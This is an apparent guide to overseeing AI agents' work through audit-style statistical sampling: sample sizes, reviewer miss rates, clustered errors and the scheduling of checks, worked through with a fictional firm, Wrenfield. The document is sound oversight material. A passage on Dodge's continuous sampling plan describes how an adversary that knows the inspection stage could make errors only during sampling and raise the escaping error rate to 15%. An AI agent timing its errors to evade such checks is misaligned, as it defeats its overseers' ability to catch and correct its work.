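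Sometimes a reviewer can't check an item because a document or part of the trace is missing. Auditors testing a control ordinarily count such items as deviations, and overseers of agents should do the same. Otherwise an agent that kept poor records would appear to make fewer errors.

The tolerable rate is the highest error rate the overseer will accept, and the overseer should set it before the check so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when an auditor wants strong evidence from the sample alone that a control works, and 10% or more when the auditor plans to rely on the control less or has other evidence. These rates apply to breaches of procedure. Applied to the entries in Wrenfield's ledger, a 5% rate would allow 500 wrong entries a month.

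A better starting point is how much damage the company can tolerate. If a wrong entry takes 15 minutes to correct and the finance team can spare 25 hours a month, the team can correct 100 entries a month, or 1% of 10,000. This assumes that someone finds the errors promptly. If nobody found them for ten months, the ledger would contain 1,000 wrong entries, which would take 250 hours to correct. A lower tolerable rate also means reviewers have to check more items, because it takes a larger sample to show that the error rate is below it.

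### Items to check in full

For some items a single error is unacceptable, and no sample can show that the error rate is zero. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one so large that an error in it alone could exceed the total error they can tolerate. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (AICPA, 2017), a chapter from a guide by the American accountants' institute, describes a company that has added $2 million of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Five large additions account for $1.6 million and 400 small ones for the other $400,000. The auditor examines all five large additions, then decides whether to sample the small ones based on the risk of error in them, even though the five make up 80% of the money.

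When reviewers check every item in a group, those items no longer belong to the population for sampling, and auditors may not project the results to the rest. The same applies to items that a reviewer picks because they look odd. Suppose 40 of Wrenfield's payments in March exceed $50,000, and a reviewer who checks them all finds four errors. The 10% error rate applies only to those 40 payments. To estimate the rate for the other 9,960, the reviewer needs a separate random sample of them.

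A full check removes the sampling risk, but reviewers can still miss errors. It is also practical only when reviewers have time to check every item. If Wrenfield's screening software raises 300 alerts a month, a person can review every one that the agent dismisses.

| Task, in order of priority | Where the list starts | What counts as an error | Tolerable rate | What to check in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
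| Clearing sanctions alerts | The customer database and the government's list, then the software's record of alerts | A dismissal that the evidence doesn't support, an alert still open after one working day, or a customer whom the software never screened | None | Every dismissed alert |
| Nightly backups | The hosting company's bill | A database with no backup from last night that restores and contains yesterday's records | 2%, or about 8 of 403 a month | Every backup of the ledger database |
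| Matching transactions | The bank statement | A wrong customer, invoice or amount, or no matched entry after three working days | 1%, or 100 a month | Payments over $50,000 |

The figure for backups is 2% because the previous night's copy is usually available if one night's backup is bad, and the loss is one day's records. Wrenfield can't accept losing a day of its ledger, so it restores every backup of the ledger database and samples the others.

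## How many items to check

Wrenfield has decided to tolerate wrong matches in up to 1% of its transactions. Nobody has time to check 10,000 matches a month, so a reviewer has to judge them from a sample. The PCAOB's AS 2315 standard defines sampling risk as the possibility that the auditor would reach a different conclusion by testing every item in the same way. The reviewer may accept bad work because the sample happens to contain few errors, or reject good work because it happens to contain many. The PCAOB worries more about wrong acceptance, because nobody looks again at work that has passed, whereas a wrong rejection usually leads to further checks that correct the conclusion.

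### Samples without errors

The simplest plan is to accept the month's work only if the sample contains no errors at all. Suppose a share *p* of the matches is wrong. A match picked at random is then correct with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such matches are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let *p* be the tolerable rate and *b* the risk of wrong acceptance that Wrenfield is willing to run. The sample is large enough if

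(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *b*.

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(*b*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a tolerable rate of 1% and a risk of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the reviewer needs 299 items. If 1% or more of the matches were wrong, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would contain no errors.

| Tolerable rate | Clean items needed at 10% risk | At 5% risk | At 1% risk |
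|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The sample size depends far more on the tolerable rate than on the risk. Dividing the rate by ten multiplies the sample by ten, while cutting the risk from 5% to 1% increases it by only about half. At five minutes per match, checking 299 matches takes about 25 hours and checking 2,995 takes about 250.

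When *p* is small, *n* in the 5% column is about 3/*p*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* and ln(0.05) is close to −3. Rearranging this gives the rule of three: after *n* items without an error, the highest error rate still consistent with the sample, at 5% risk, is about 3/*n*. That bound is 3% after 100 clean items and 1% after 300.

The rule is useful for judging other people's checks. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that search for studies of how well people and AI work together, screen them, and extract the results for a combined analysis. A separate audit agent rechecked the figures taken from 30 randomly chosen papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still consistent with errors in as many as one paper in ten. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step themselves, and sensibly call this a sanity check,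 not a formal study of reliability.

Auditors' usual sample sizes need the same caution. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) asked the sampling experts of six large accounting firms how they test whether a company's staff follow its controls. The firms that gave figures mostly planned for no errors, a tolerable error rate of 5% to 10% and a risk of 5% to 10%, which requires 22 to 59 items. These sample sizes are reasonable for auditors, who have other evidence about the same accounts. An overseer who copies them without such evidence accepts that 500 to 1,000 of Wrenfield's 10,000 matches could be wrong.

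### Samples with errors

When the reviewer does find errors, the bound rises. The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), an early edition of the accountants' guide, gives a factor for each number of errors. At 5% risk the factors are 3.00 for no errors, 4.75 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.76 for three. Dividing the factor by the sample size gives the approximate bound, so one error in 300 items gives 4.75/300, or about 1.6%. The guide's later tables, which the textbook publisher McGraw Hill reprints, give these bounds at 5% risk:

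| Items checked | No errors | One error | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

After one error in 300, the sample no longer rules out a rate above 1%, even though the best single estimate, 0.33%, is well under Wrenfield's limit. The PCAOB's own example is less strict. In it, 60 items with no deviations can support a tolerable rate of 5%, while two or more deviations may not. The example leaves a single deviation to the auditor's judgement, although one deviation in 60 raises the upper bound on the rate to 7.7%.

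A plan that allows no errors will also often fail good agents. Suppose the matching agent gets one match in 200 wrong, half the tolerable rate. The chance that 299 random matches are all correct is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, so Wrenfield would fail an acceptable agent in almost four months out of five. If the agent's true error rate were 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. This plan therefore suits agents whose error rate is far below the limit.

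The remedy is to check a larger sample and accept a few errors. For a tolerable rate of 5% at 5% risk, the AICPA's sample sizes rise from 59 when the auditor expects no errors to 93 for an expected rate of 1%, 181 for 2% and 361 for 3%. By the same method, if Wrenfield expects a rate of 0.5%, it should check about 1,185 matches and accept up to six errors. That would take roughly 100 hours, and an agent with that error rate would still pass only about 62% of the time. Finding and fixing the cause of the errors may take less work.

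Checking in stages can also save work. The AICPA describes a plan for a tolerable error rate of 5% and a risk of 10%. The auditor checks 50 items and stops if the sample has no errors. Otherwise the auditor continues to 101 items and accepts the control if there is no more than one error in total. The limit rises to two errors at 152 items and three at 203, the maximum sample. The test ends whenever the auditor finds a fourth error. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the auditor checks 65 items on average, compared with 77 for a fixed sample.

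The stages have to be planned from the start. A reviewer who finds errors in 299 matches, blames bad luck and draws another 299 gives the agent two chances to pass, which raises the risk of accepting a 1% error rate from 5% to nearly 10%. If the reviewer draws the second sample only when the first contains exactly one error, the risk rises only to 5.7%. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let their auditors double a sample after a deviation and accept the control if the additional items are clean. An expert at another firm said its auditors rarely do this, because a larger sample is likely to turn up more deviations.

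Some overseers would prefer to look at the results as each check comes in. Ordinary bounds don't allow for this, because someone who looks often enough will eventually see results that look good only by chance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough to all hold at once, however often someone looks. Each bound is wider than the one a fixed sample of the same size would give.

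All these methods measure an error rate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) instead aims to limit the errors left after people have reviewed some of the decisions. The AI gives a confidence score with each decision, and the method uses the scores to choose which decisions a person should review. It aims to send as few as possible to review while keeping the errors in unreviewed decisions below a target share of all decisions. The guarantee becomes exact only over a long series of decisions, but it doesn't require the error rate to stay constant. Wrenfield could use such a method to limit the errors left in its ledger, as long as its reviewers recognise errors in the decisions they check.

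### The size of the population

For large populations, the number of items to check hardly depends on the population's size, though people often expect it to be a fixed percentage. If 1% of the matches are wrong, each random pick has a 1% chance of being wrong, whether there are ten thousand matches or ten million. In the AICPA's example, with a tolerable rate of 5%, an expected rate of 1% and a risk of 5%, the auditor needs 93 items from a population of 100,000, the same 93 from 5,000, and 87 from 500. The number falls much further only in very small populations, to 64 out of 100 and 45 out of 50.

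Wrenfield checks its 40 largest payments in full, which leaves 9,960. To rule out 100 or more wrong matches among them, the reviewer must sample 293 and find none, only six fewer than for an unlimited population. Population size matters more for backups, because there are only 372 a month, excluding the ledger database. Eight bad backups would exceed the 2% limit. To rule out eight or more at 5% risk, the reviewer needs 116 successful restores, compared with 149 for an unlimited population.

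A company ten times Wrenfield's size therefore needs about the same sample size for the same assurance about its error rate, which means much less checking per transaction. But a 1% error rate across 100,000 matches means 1,000 errors. If the larger company can correct no more errors than Wrenfield can, it needs a lower tolerable rate and therefore a larger sample.

These calculations are valid only for random selection. Five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues also permit haphazard selection, in which auditors pick items without a conscious pattern, although there is some evidence that they struggle to do this without bias. Taking every hundredth item from a random starting point usually works, but the AICPA warns about lists with a pattern. If a payroll lists building workers in teams of ten with the crew leader first, a sample of every tenth name will contain either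 only leaders or none. Similarly, if an agent works in batches of 100, a reviewer who takes every hundredth match might see only the first in each batch. A spreadsheet can generate random numbers in seconds, so there is little reason to risk a biased sample.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. AS 2315 treats failures to do so as part of nonsampling risk, which covers everything that can go wrong in an audit except an unrepresentative sample. An auditor may choose a test that can't reveal the error, or examine a document that contains an error and not notice it. This can happen even when the auditor examines every item. The standard adds, optimistically, that good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible. An amendment that the PCAOB (2024) adopted changes the last sentence of the standard's paragraph on this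 risk from 15 December 2026, but only to remove a reference to a standard that the board is withdrawing.

For agents' work the claim is doubtful, because the errors are rare and look like correct results. Fortunately, the formula is easy to adjust. If reviewers notice a share *s* of the errors they look at, an item shows up as an error with probability *s* × *p* instead of *p*, and the sample size becomes

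*n* ≥ ln(*b*) / ln(1 − *sp*).

At *s* = 0.6, which is a miss rate of 40%, the reviewer is in effect looking for errors at a rate of 0.6%.

| Share of errors that reviewers notice | Clean items needed for a 1% limit at 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 60% | 498 |
| 40% | 748 |
| 20% | 1,497 |

The bound from a finished sample must also be divided by *s*. One error in 300 items gives a bound of 1.6% with perfect reviewers and about 2.6% at *s* = 0.6. Even in Wrenfield's full check of dismissed sanctions alerts, reviewers with *s* = 0.6 would miss four out of ten wrong dismissals.

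The value of *s* has to be estimated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes reviewers whose error rates have been measured on examples with settled answers from reviewers whose reliability is unknown. If the error rates have been measured, the results can be corrected for both missed errors and false alarms. If reliability is unknown, a single human verdict on each output generally can't establish the true accuracy, however many outputs people review. For example, if reviewers find errors in 0.3% of a very large sample, the true rate could be 0.3% with perfect reviewers or 1.5% with reviewers who notice one error in five, and checking more items would not show which is correct.

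A measured value of *s* can also go out of date. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* studies language models that judge agents' work, and warns that a judge's error rates may depend on the traces it reads, so a rate measured on one agent doesn't generally hold for another. The same caution seems wise for human reviewers. If Wrenfield replaced its matching agent with one that wrote more convincing explanations, its staff might notice fewer of its errors, and a sample size based on the old value of *s* would then be too small.

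For some errors, *s* is zero. At the law firm in Mercor's benchmark, for example, fees were missing from both balances, so a reviewer who only compared the two would never notice. Checking more items doesn't help in such cases, and the reviewer needs a different test, such as starting from the lawyers' bills.

### Errors that come in clusters

Agents' errors often come in groups. Suppose Wrenfield's matching agent works through the month in 100 runs of 100 payments each, and in five of the runs it loads an old customer list and gets every match wrong. The error rate is 5%. A reviewer who picks 300 payments at random from the whole month will almost certainly include some of the wrong ones. But opening a run takes time, so the reviewer may prefer to open three runs and check all 300 payments in them. There is then an 86% chance that all three are good runs and the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

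The 300 payments in the second check count as only three independent observations. The AICPA makes the same point about an auditor who examines every voucher from three days of the year. It treats this as a sample of three out of 250 business days, however many vouchers those days contain, and considers it generally too small to support a conclusion.

Most faults are less extreme and spoil part of a run. Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ* (rho), which is 0 if errors fall independently and 1 if each run is either entirely right or entirely wrong. A sample of *n* items, taken *m* to a run from a few of many runs, is worth roughly

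*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent items. With *ρ* = 0.1, the 300 payments from three runs are worth about 28. If all of them are correct, the rule of three gives a bound of about 11%, not 1%.

Wrenfield can avoid this by spreading the same 300 checks across all 100 runs, three payments from each, which is certain to include any run that went entirely wrong. If that is the only kind of fault the company is looking for, one payment from each run is enough, provided the reviewer would recognise the error. Checking fewer runs is risky when a single bad one matters, because the reviewer would have to check 95 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of including it.

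Spreading the sample solves the problem for the month that has ended, but a forecast for the next month depends on the number of runs checked rather than the number of items. If the agent handled all 10,000 payments in a single run, even checking every payment would show only that one run went well. Benchek and colleagues found that agents often fail in one run on a task they solved in another. A forecast that no more than 5% of future runs will go wrong needs about 59 good runs, and it holds only while the model, instructions and kind of work stay the same.

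The overseer also has to decide what to count as one run. The audit agent in *AutoAnalysis* checked many figures but counted its sample in papers. This is the safer choice, because an agent that misreads a paper's main table may get all of that paper's figures wrong. Likewise, if one of Wrenfield's databases has a faulty backup setting, its backup will be bad every night, and restoring a healthy database 31 times won't reveal the fault. Restoring one backup from each of the 13 databases would find such a fault with far less work than restoring 116 backups chosen at random, though it could easily miss a failure that affected a single night.

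### Sampling by money

Counting items treats a $20 payment and a $40,000 payment as equally important. A company checking a ledger may care more about how much money is in the wrong place. In that case, auditors often use monetary unit sampling, which the AICPA's guide calls probability-proportional-to-size sampling. It was the dominant method for testing amounts among the six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues.

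The method gives every dollar the same chance of selection and then checks the whole payment or balance to which a selected dollar belongs. The guide compares each dollar to a hook that catches the item containing it. Auditors first work out the distance between hooks:

interval = tolerable error in dollars / factor for the accepted risk.

The factor at 5% risk with no expected errors is 3, the same number as in the rule of three. In the guide's example, accounts totaling $500,000 have a tolerable error of $15,000. The interval is $15,000 / 3 = $5,000, and the number of selections is $500,000 / $5,000 = 100. The auditor picks a random starting point in the first interval, say the 2,000th dollar, then adds up the accounts in order and selects those containing the 2,000th dollar, the 7,000th, the 12,000th, and so on. An account of $5,000 or more is certain to be selected, and one of $2,500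 has a 50% chance.

If all the selected accounts are correct, the auditor can conclude at 5% risk that the accounts as a whole are overstated by no more than $15,000. One completely false account raises that limit to 4.75 times the $5,000 interval, or $23,750. An auditor who expects some errors should therefore use a shorter interval from the start. For $3,000 of expected error, the guide gives an interval of $3,400 and 147 selections.

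Suppose Wrenfield's 9,960 smaller payments total $8 million and the company will tolerate $80,000 in the wrong accounts. The interval is $26,667, which gives 300 selections, about the same as for a 1% limit on items, but larger payments are now more likely to be selected. A $20,000 payment has a 75% chance of selection, compared with 3% if the reviewer picks 300 payments at random. A $100 payment has less than a 0.4% chance. Sampling by money is better when the harm grows with the amount and a few large payments make up much of the total.

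This method is wrong when small items matter as much as large ones. A $50 payment to a person under sanctions is still a breach, a backup has no dollar value, and a customer whose $30 goes missing will still complain. The method is also less likely to select amounts that were recorded too low. If the agent records a $9,000 payment as $90, the entry has a hundredth of the chance of being selected that it should have, and an entry of zero has no chance. The AICPA therefore recommends the method mainly for finding overstatements and suggests testing zero and negative balances separately. Wrenfield can avoid much of this problem by taking the amounts from the bank statement instead of the ledger, since the agent's mistakes don't affect what the bank recorded.

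### Rare and catastrophic errors

A random sample of practical size is unlikely to catch the errors that could ruin a company, because they may occur once in 10,000 items or less. To support a bound of one in 10,000 at 5% risk, a reviewer must check 29,956 items and find no errors, which at Wrenfield means checking every payment for three months. A bound of one in a million requires about three million items. If the agent makes one catastrophic match each month, a monthly random sample of 299 payments has a 3% chance of including it. Over a year, the reviewer has about a 31% chance of seeing at least one of the twelve, and less if reviewers miss errors in the payments they check.

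A clean sample of 299 therefore shows only that a clean result would have been unlikely if 1% or more of the month's matches had contained an error the reviewer could recognise. The ledger may still contain dozens of wrong entries, and any one of them could be very costly. The sample also provides no evidence about payments missing from the list, and little about next month if the agent changes.

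The chance that work is within the limit after a clean sample also depends on how likely bad work was beforehand, so a 5% risk does not mean 95% certainty. Suppose the agent has good months, with an error rate of 0.1%, and bad months, with a rate of 1%. If half of its months are bad, a clean sample leaves a 6% chance that the current month is bad. If nine out of ten are bad, the chance is 38%. Wrenfield should therefore be slower to trust a clean sample from a new or recently troubled agent than from one with a long good record.

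A small sample can be likely to catch an error if the checker knows where to look. AS 2315 allows auditors to divide a population into similar groups and sample each separately. Suppose 50 of Wrenfield's matches a month are wrong because the agent confuses similar names. A random sample of 299 from the whole month has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. If Wrenfield can list the 200 payments from customers with similar names, and all 50 errors are among them, a random sample of 11 from that list has a 96% chance.

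It also helps to look for the fault instead of the harm. Sanctioned people rarely opened accounts at Starling Bank, so someone sampling its customers could have checked thousands without finding one. But the fault that would have let them in affected all but 39 of the 3,088 names on the sanctions list. Running one randomly chosen name from the list through the screening would have had a 99% chance of exposing the fault by producing no alert.

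This works only for faults that somebody has thought of. Checking a larger sample to catch a rare, unforeseen and catastrophic error is a poor use of the reviewer's time. Wrenfield would do better to limit how much a single error can cost, for example by requiring a person to approve any payment above a set amount.

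## How often to check

Besides choosing a sample size for each check, Wrenfield has to decide how long to wait between checks. If a backup job breaks the day after a clean test, its backups will be useless until the next test, or until somebody needs a backup and discovers the fault. Testing more often shortens that period but costs more. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for the interval with the lowest total cost.

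### The cheapest interval

The formula applies to faults that last until someone repairs them, such as a wrong setting that spoils every backup from then on. Suppose hidden failures, which nobody would notice in normal operation, occur at an average rate of *r* a day, and staff test the system every *T* days. If a failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, it lasts *T*/2 days on average before a test reveals it, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also shows. With *r* failures a day lasting *T*/2 days each, the share of time in which the system is broken and nobody knows is about

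*rT*/2.

Revealing events, such as restores, happen at a rate of *d* a day, and each one that meets a broken system costs *H*. The expected loss is therefore *d* × *H* × *rT*/2 a day. If a test costs *c*, testing costs *c*/*T* a day, and the total is

*C*(*T*) = *c*/*T* + *drHT*/2.

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−*c*/*T*² + *drH*/2 = 0,

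which gives

*T* = √(2*c* / (*drH*)).

At this interval, the company spends as much on tests as it expects to lose from failures.

Wrenfield already restores its ledger database every night, so the question concerns the other 12. One test restores the latest copy of each and costs $150. A fault silently breaks the backups once in 200 days on average, so *r* is 0.005. The company needs to restore something twice a year, which makes *d* about 0.0055, and a failed restore costs $80,000. Then

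*T* = √(300 / (0.0055 × 0.005 × 80,000)) ≈ 11.7,

or a test about every 12 days. The backups will be broken about 3% of the time. If nobody tests, only a failed restore reveals a fault. On average, the backups then work for 200 days and stay broken for about 183 days until the next restore, so they are broken about 48% of the time.

The costs below come from a slightly more exact calculation, in which staff also repair any fault that a restore reveals.

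| Tests | Share of time broken | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.2% | $55,100 |
| Every week | 1.7% | $10,600 |
| Every 12 days | 2.9% | $9,200 |
| Every 30 days | 6.8% | $12,700 |
| Every 90 days | 17% | $27,500 |
| Never | 48% | $76,300 |

The cost changes little near the minimum, so rough inputs are good enough. If Wrenfield's estimate of *r* is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two and the cost rises by about 25%. The company had also already set a 2% limit on the rate of bad backups. If a fault can spoil every database at once, a test every 12 days doesn't meet that limit, but a weekly test does, for about $1,400 more a year.

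A new system has no record from which to estimate *r*, so Nowlan and Heap recommend assuming a conservatively high failure rate at first. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3/200 a day after 200 days of clean tests. Assuming that rate would also mean testing about once a week.

A company that can't put a price on a failure can instead set a goal for availability, the chance that an item will work when someone needs it. In Nowlan and Heap's example, an item fails once in 2,000 hours on average and mechanics inspect it every 500. It has a 78% chance of surviving from one inspection to the next, so its average availability is about (1.00 + 0.78)/2, or 89%. Nowlan and Heap report that 95% is a common goal where safety is not at stake. By the *rT*/2 formula, that goal would require inspecting the item in their example every 200 hours and Wrenfield's backups every 20 days.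 Airlines test some hidden functions, such as the fire warning for an engine, before every flight.

The cost formula assumes that a test finds every failure. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, consider tests that miss a failure with probability *b*. Their formula multiplies the best interval by √((1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*)), so a miss rate of 40% would reduce Wrenfield's interval from 12 days to 8. This adjustment works only if each repeat test has a fresh chance of finding the same fault. A test that confirms that a database opens but does not check the records will miss an empty table every time.

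Tests can also do damage. *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis*, from the engineering software company Bentley, offers a formula that includes the chance that a test leaves the device broken. For backups, the danger is that someone restores an old copy over the live database by mistake.

More seriously, the formula treats failures as independent of the events that reveal them, but GitLab lost its standby copy and its live data in the same repair. When one event destroys the data and disables the backup, a company is more likely to find its backup broken than *rT*/2 suggests.

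### Losses that grow by the day

A broken backup costs nothing until someone needs it, but a fault in the matching agent adds wrong entries every day. For such work, replace *dH* with *k*, the damage per day until discovery. The total cost becomes *c*/*T* + *rkT*/2, and the cheapest interval is

*T* = √(2*c* / (*rk*)).

Suppose the matching agent develops a new fault once every 200 days, and each fault causes 50 wrong entries a month that take 15 minutes each to correct. At $60 an hour, an undetected fault adds about $25 of damage a day. A random sample of 299 matches takes 25 hours to check and costs $1,500, so the best interval between checks is about 155 days, even if the sample always finds the fault. Checking 11 payments from customers with similar names takes about an hour and costs $60. If the fault is that the agent confuses similar names, this check is very likely to find it, and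 the best interval is 31 days.

A quick test for a known kind of fault is therefore worth running far more often than a broad sample. The intervals are too long if a wrong entry also loses Wrenfield a customer, because *k* here includes only staff time. They are also too long if one wrong entry leads to others, as probably happened in AccountingBench. An estimate of *k* from the first days of a fault would leave out those later errors.

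### Whether testing pays at all

Lienhardt and colleagues developed their model at Airbus to help airlines schedule tests for a whole fleet. In the model, the failure rate and the rate of operational demands can change over time. An airline can set a minimum chance of getting through each interval without an unscheduled repair, and the model searches for the cheapest interval that meets that minimum.

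Their worked example is a pressure relief valve, which releases steam or another fluid when the pressure gets too high. On average, the valve fails once every 5,000 flight hours and an aircraft needs it once every 900. A test costs $15. Repairing a failure costs $60 if a test finds it and $150 if it is found in use. For ten aircraft over 10,000 hours, testing every 500 hours is cheapest and costs about a quarter less than never testing. An airline that wants about an 80% chance of avoiding unscheduled repairs in each interval has to test at least every 1,700 hours, so the 500-hour schedule is well within that limit.

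The simple formula gives an interval of about 390 hours between checks for the same valve. This is too short because the formula ignores the failures that ordinary use reveals, but by the Airbus model's cost formula, the shorter interval adds only about 1% to the cost.

The result depends more on whether the $15 cost of a test covers all ten aircraft, as in the model, or only one. If testing each aircraft's valve cost $15, no testing schedule would be cheaper than waiting for the valves to fail in use, because a failure in use costs only $90 more than one found in a test.

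In *Optimal Maintenance Policy for a Technical System Subject to Hidden Faults*, Malinowski (2021) derives general conditions under which inspections cost less than waiting for damage. In his model, a hazardous event damages a faulty system only with some probability, just as a spark near a leaking gas tank may or may not set off an explosion. Similarly, a restore at Wrenfield might not need any of the broken files. If a typical fault would affect only half of the restores, the company should halve *d*.

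The case for testing Wrenfield's backups is strong. With the figures above, a test would be worth paying up to nearly $20,000 for, because a failed restore costs so much and restores are too rare to reveal faults quickly.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A backup test asks whether one system works. Matching produces a stream of separate items, and reviewers can correct the wrong ones as they find them. Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for such streams in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

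1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen without bias. On finding an error, return to step 1.

The amount of checking adjusts itself to the error rate. Let *p* be the share of items that are wrong. Full checking lasts for an average of

*u* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

items. Sampling lasts until a checked item is wrong, which takes 1/*p* checks on average, while 1/(*fp*) items go by. Dividing the items checked by all the items gives the share that reviewers check in the long run:

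*F* = (*u* + 1/*p*) / (*u* + 1/(*fp*)) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ).

When *i* = 50, *f* = 10% and the error rate is 1%, a period of full checking lasts about 65 items and a period of sampling about 1,000, of which reviewers check 100. They check 165 items out of 1,065, or about 16%. At an error rate of 5%, full checking lasts about 240 items and sampling only 200, and the share they check rises to 59%.

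| Agent's error rate | Share of items checked | Error rate left after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The remaining error rate never averages more than about 2.2%, because reviewers check and correct more as the agent gets worse. This is above Wrenfield's 1% limit, which the company could meet with *i* = 212 and *f* = 2%. If the agent got 0.5% of its matches wrong, reviewers would then check about 560 matches a month, which would take about 46 hours. All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they look at.

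Sampling a smaller fraction *f* of the matches saves work, but reviewers take longer to notice when the agent starts making more errors. If its error rate jumps to 5% during sampling, an average of 1,000 matches go by before reviewers find an error at *f* = 2%, compared with 200 at *f* = 10%. For each error they find while sampling, they miss an average of 49 at *f* = 2% and nine at *f* = 10%.

The formulas describe a long stream. In Mayureesawan's simulations, they were very good approximations for streams of at least 2,000 items, so they should work for a month of matches but not for a month of backups.

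They also require a constant error rate and errors that occur independently, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman call statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that Dodge's plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a higher one. For *i* = 50 and *f* = 10%, the limit rises from 2.2% to 15%. The worst case is a process that makes no errors during full checking and gets everything wrong during sampling. On average, reviewers catch the tenth wrong item after missing nine, and the next 50 items are all correct, so nine errors get through in every 60 items.

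Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this case hardly realistic, because it would take an "evil demon" who knows the stage of the inspection and tries to outsmart the inspector. For Wrenfield, clustered errors are the more likely problem. A later variant that Hryniewicz describes helps with these. When inspectors find an error during sampling, they check every item in the segment it came from, which for an agent would naturally be the run, and then return to full checking.

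Dodge's rule can also be disruptive, because a single error brings back full checking. In a variant he and a colleague proposed in 1951, inspectors continue to sample after an error and return to full checking only if they find another within the next *k* items, with *k* usually equal to *i*. This variant gives weaker protection against a sudden breakdown, so in a further version inspectors also check the four items immediately after the first error.

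Returning to full checking demands a lot from a company whose agent works faster than its staff. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US Department of Defense standard for accepting goods from suppliers, allows continuous sampling only where there is enough space, equipment and staff to inspect everything when necessary. Wrenfield's agent makes about 480 matches per working day, and checking them all would take 40 hours. The company would have to hold back the agent's output, or slow the agent down, until reviewers had seen enough correct matches in a row.

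### Changes to the agent

Under *MIL-STD-1916*'s version of Dodge's plan, inspectors must also resume full checking if production stops for more than three operating days, or if the units no longer share the same configuration or no longer come from stable conditions. A pause matters less for an agent than for a factory, although the data and connected systems may have changed in the meantime.

A long run of correct matches is evidence about the agent that made them. A new model, prompt, tool or data source is a change of configuration, and it puts a different agent on the work. The new agent may well be better, but if it has a systematic fault, the fault will probably affect many items from the start, and checking every item can reveal it before the errors pile up.

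Changes to the systems around the model matter too, as GitLab's mismatched software versions showed. After any change to the backup job, the storage or the database software, Wrenfield should restore a copy of every database without waiting for the next scheduled test. It should also record the model's version with each run, so that staff can notice and respond if the supplier updates it.

Fifty correct items in a row after a change are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets 1% of its matches wrong has a 61% chance of getting the first 50 right, and one that gets 5% wrong has an 8% chance. Requiring 212 correct items in a row (*i* = 212) lowers the 1% agent's chance of passing to 12%.

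The interval formula has a similar weakness, because it assumes that a fault is equally likely to begin on any day. This is a reasonable assumption for a valve in the middle of its life. Agents probably develop more faults just after a change and fewer once staff have fixed the early ones. Kaio and Osaki's method allows for a changing rate by setting the number of checks per day at time *t* to

*n*(*t*) = √(*k* *r*(*t*) / (2*c*)),

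where *r*(*t*) is the failure rate at that time. The frequency of checks rises with the square root of the failure rate. If Wrenfield believes that its backups are four times as likely to break in the month after an upgrade, it should test them twice as often, or about every six days, and then return to 12.

The rate can also rise with time. Kaio and Osaki work through an example of a system that ages, with an average life of 200 units of time. In the best schedule, the first check comes at 123 units, and the next three follow at intervals of about 77, 70 and 67. Their approximate method produces a schedule that costs less than 0.5% more. An agent that starts each month from its own uncorrected books may also have a rising rate. If so, the checks should become more frequent until someone corrects the books.

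Kaio and Osaki find that when inspections can miss failures, the first inspection should come after a longer wait than the later ones, because in such models a new system is certain to work at the start. This would be bad advice for agents, whose work can be wrong from the first day, as Starling's screening was.

Other faults depend on the date. A job may run out of a monthly quota, or an agent may meet a type of refund that customers request only at the end of the year. Wrenfield should check such work just after those dates, whatever the average interval between checks. When nobody knows the chance of failure, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst possible expected cost.

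### Tightening and relaxing the checks

*MIL-STD-1916* sets three levels of inspection for goods that arrive in batches: normal, tightened and reduced. Inspectors move to the tightened level when two batches out of the last five or fewer have failed. Correcting the errors in a failed batch doesn't remove it from the count. This is a good rule for agents, because otherwise a reviewer who fixed every wrong match could hide that the agent kept making them.

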